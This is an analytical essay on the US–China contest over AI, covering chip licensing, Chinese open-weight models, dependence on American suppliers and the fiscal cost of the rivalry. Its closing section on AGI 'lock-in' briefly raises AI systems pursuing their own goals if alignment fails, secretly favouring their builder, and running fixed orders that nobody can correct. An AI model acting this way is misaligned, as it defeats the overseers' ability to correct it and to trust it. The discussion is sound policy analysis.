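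Singapore signed a declaration of common cause on Sunday and came under American chip licensing on Monday. The United States had a good reason for the licensing, because Chinese companies rent chips in south-east Asia. But it was deciding alone who could have the chips, a day after promising cooperation, whereas the IMF's rules at least gave weaker members votes.

The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September includes no other countries, and so far it commits the two to little more than incident warnings and further talks. It could eventually lead to rules for other countries, as American and Soviet talks led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But unlike that treaty, an AI agreement that offered other countries nothing in return would be hard to enforce, because they can already download capable models.

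### What partners can use instead

Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a customer has downloaded. A ministry in Brazil can run one on its own computers, adapt it to Portuguese and keep using it whatever happens between Beijing and Washington. The ministry would still depend on China for the next version and on a chip supplier for the hardware, but the supplier of a closed model can raise the price or end the service overnight.

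In the year to August 2025, new Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads of open models, slightly more than the American share, according to researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's automated tests may download the same model hundreds of times, while another company may download it once and serve a million customers.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, reflect actual use more closely. Chinese open models processed an average of about 13 per cent of its weekly text in the year to late 2025, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Its customers are mostly developers who can easily switch models, so the share among hospitals or banks is probably lower. By revenue, the strictest measure, OpenAI and Anthropic are still far ahead of their Chinese rivals, but that measure excludes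 people who downloaded a model for free. Chinese developers could therefore deprive the United States of dependent customers without earning much themselves.

Countries can also build their own models. Tugendhat and Ahlberg's *The Two Empires of AI* counts a country as sovereign in AI only if it can design, train, run and secure the most capable kind of model. Hardly any country outside the United States and China comes close to that standard. In 2024 American organisations produced 40 notable models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. India approved a national programme in 2024 with about $1.25 billion for five years, which is less than the largest American technology companies will together invest in an average day of 2026.

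A country without a frontier model of its own can still have some bargaining power, because it can adapt a foreign one, as many do. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a 2025 version of its model for south-east Asian languages on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore also belongs to an American supply-chain group and buys American chips under licence. If other countries rely on both America and China in this way, both powers will have some influence over them, but neither will be able to set all the rules.

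### What has changed since 1945

Private companies own the best AI models, whereas the American government built and owned the atomic bomb and held the gold behind the dollar. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the leading laboratories "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right", and their interests can differ from the government's. Anthropic, for example, refused to remove safeguards from its technology despite official pressure. A foreign government that wants a reliable supply therefore needs promises from both the company and Washington. The contrast with the postwar order is only partial, because private companies also made the tractors that Europe received under the Marshall Plan, but the American government paid for those and could decide who got them.

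Washington also faces a competitor it did not have in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union could not supply western Europe with dollars, food and machinery on anything like the American scale. Marshall aid therefore only had to be better than going without. China now sells cheap and capable AI almost everywhere, and Huawei has expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. An American offer today has to be better than the Chinese one.

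Partners have reasons to doubt American promises too, after the tariffs of 2025, the withdrawals of January 2026 and the threats over Greenland. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* argues that the story that tied American power to AI is crumbling on both sides. Europeans had doubts in 1945 as well. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and Washington had just ended Lend-Lease aid to Britain without warning. They accepted American leadership anyway because they badly needed the help and were increasingly afraid of Moscow. Such doubts make an American order harder to build, but a serious enough threat from China could still outweigh them.

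### Dependence in place of consent

Perhaps none of this matters much if countries become so dependent on American chips and cloud services that leaving is impractical. A member can leave NATO on a year's notice, but replacing a national network of Nvidia chips, the software written for them and the staff trained to use them could take much longer. Companies and ministries make this kind of commitment one contract at a time, so the American government can obtain it without a vote in any other country's parliament.

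Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt develop this view in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026. According to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they define an empire as a state with authority over wide territories without the clear consent of the people it governs. In their account, Britain became dominant more through coal stations, the Suez Canal, undersea telegraph cables and the City of London than through its colonies, many of which were worth little. Chips, minerals and AI models give the United States and China a denser network of this kind, and each can open or close parts of it at will. They think the two countries can make others dependent without forming alliances or using force.

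The American order that Lundestad called an "empire by invitation" also rested on the dollar, American banks, military bases and the nuclear umbrella. But members of NATO and the IMF got votes, consultation or a formal promise in return, rather than just the contract that a cloud company's customer gets.

Dependence also tends to weaken once the stronger country exploits it. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denied that it had cut off the court. That autumn the court decided to move to office software from a German state-owned company. An email system is far easier to replace than a data centre, but after the episode governments across Europe began asking how much they relied on American suppliers.

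Chips also age quickly. Owners usually write them off over about five or six years, so a country that bought American chips in 2026 will have to choose a supplier again in the early 2030s. Software and habit would favour staying with the same supplier, but that might not be enough if Huawei's chips were by then as good and much cheaper. Dependence on chips can outlast a lead in models, but it probably wouldn't last long after the lead in chips was lost. The postwar institutions, by contrast, kept their members for decades after western Europe had caught up economically.

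### Could the cost of an AI empire exhaust its owner?

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think the contest may depend more on who can pay for it than on who reaches AGI first. In their view, empires seldom fall to an outside enemy. More often, holding them uses up the money, the consent of the governed or the loyalty of the elite.

AI is unusually exposed to this danger because it has made software expensive. From the 1970s to the 2010s, programmers could copy a program almost for nothing and run it on cheap chips. AI models improve with size, data and training compute, so every advance takes more chips, electricity, minerals and capital. China has plenty of electricity and nearly all of the world's refined rare earths but cannot make the best chips. The United States has the chips but is short of minerals and power.

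An advance can also destroy the value of what its owner already has. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and the new battleship made the rest of the British fleet obsolete along with everyone else's, so Germany could now compete on nearly equal terms. Britain almost doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as it began to pay old-age pensions. The introduction to the Chinese translation describes this problem as a trilemma in which a great power can have two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to have all three.

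American public finances are already strained. In 2024 the United States paid about $881 billion in interest on its debt and spent about $874 billion on defence, which put it past what the essay calls the Ferguson limit, the point at which a state spends more on interest than on defence. On the present course, interest payments will be double the defence budget by 2036. American technology companies have committed more than $600 billion to investment in 2026, much of it borrowed. China reportedly plans to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres, funded mainly by long-term government bonds.

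The figures do not show that AI is bankrupting the United States. Pensions and health care account for much of the federal deficit, as the essay acknowledges, and private investors are paying for most of the data centres. Six hundred billion dollars is about 2 per cent of American output. The Royal Navy cost Britain a similar share of its income in 1913, and Britain could afford it even though battleships, unlike data centres, earned no money. The two world wars ruined Britain, leaving it with debts of about 249 per cent of output in 1945.

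The argument is stronger if the rivalry leads to war over Taiwan, a risk the essay also discusses, or if AI earns much less than investors expect. American companies can borrow so much partly because foreigners want to hold dollars. If the boom ended in a financial crisis, the government would lose tax revenue just when it needed to borrow more.

In the essay's other scenarios, the challenger overtakes the incumbent, innovation stalls in one of the two countries, or people at home revolt. Americans in Texas and Utah are already resisting new data centres. The Chinese Communist Party may fear that users will alter open models to get round its control of information.

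High costs also limit what the leader can offer partners. The United States could afford Marshall aid because it had a large surplus of goods and dollars. A leader that needs foreign capital to stay ahead will be tempted to charge its partners as much as it can, which will make the Chinese alternative look better.

### Rules that AI systems enforce

AI might also make institutions last in a way that was not possible in 1945. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

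Their reasoning starts from why human institutions change. Founders die, and their successors want different things or read the rules differently. Officials disobey, and outsiders conquer. AGI could remove most of these causes:

1. **Storing the goals.** The founders could preserve a detailed account of what they wanted, including an AI system or even a digital copy of a human mind that could interpret it. With many copies and routine error correction, no information need ever be lost.
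2. **Carrying them out.** AI systems would do the work. They would not age, and if one began to drift, the institution could restart an original copy, explain the new situation to it and compare its judgment.
3. **Defending the institution.** If most of the world's economic and military power supported the institution at the start and gave it the means to protect itself, no later opponent on earth could overthrow it.

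All this depends on people learning to build AGI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, which nobody can do now. If they fail, the AI's own goals might be the ones that last. The third step also requires far more power than any one country has, so the founders would need either an agreement that included China or the kind of domination that Fearon thinks unlikely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an institution would be feasible, but they don't claim that anyone will build it.

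A milder version could apply to an ordinary alliance. The promise in NATO's Article 5 is weak because a future US president would decide how to respond to an attack. If an AI system controlled some of the alliance's defences and had fixed instructions to use them, allies would not have to trust the president. This would be an extreme form of strategic restraint, and it would answer the objection that a strong state can always ignore its own rules. But the allies would have to trust the system with weapons and be sure that it did not secretly favour the country that built it.

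The gold standard shows what could go wrong. Suppose that in 1944 the founders of the IMF had given the American gold reserve to a machine with permanent orders to sell gold to foreign governments at the agreed price. President Nixon could not have stopped the sales in 1971. The machine would have kept selling until the vault was empty, and then failed anyway. The IMF survived because its members could change what it did.

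The moral objection to permanence is that it would preserve the founders' mistakes and prejudices along with their good ideas. Only four of the 51 original members of the United Nations were African, because European empires ruled nearly all the rest of the continent. Several of the governments that wrote the postwar rules thought this acceptable, and some U.S. states still segregated people by race. If nobody could have altered that order, the descendants of colonized and segregated people would have had to live under it indefinitely without being consulted.

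A few rules, such as a ban on engineered plagues, arguably deserve to be permanent. The founders could let everything else change, since an institution of this kind can follow instructions to amend itself or shut down. But they would have to decide who could order an amendment and how large a majority it would need. At the IMF, the United States has used its power over the amendment rules to keep a veto for eighty years, and a country with a lead in AI would have good reason to ask for the same.
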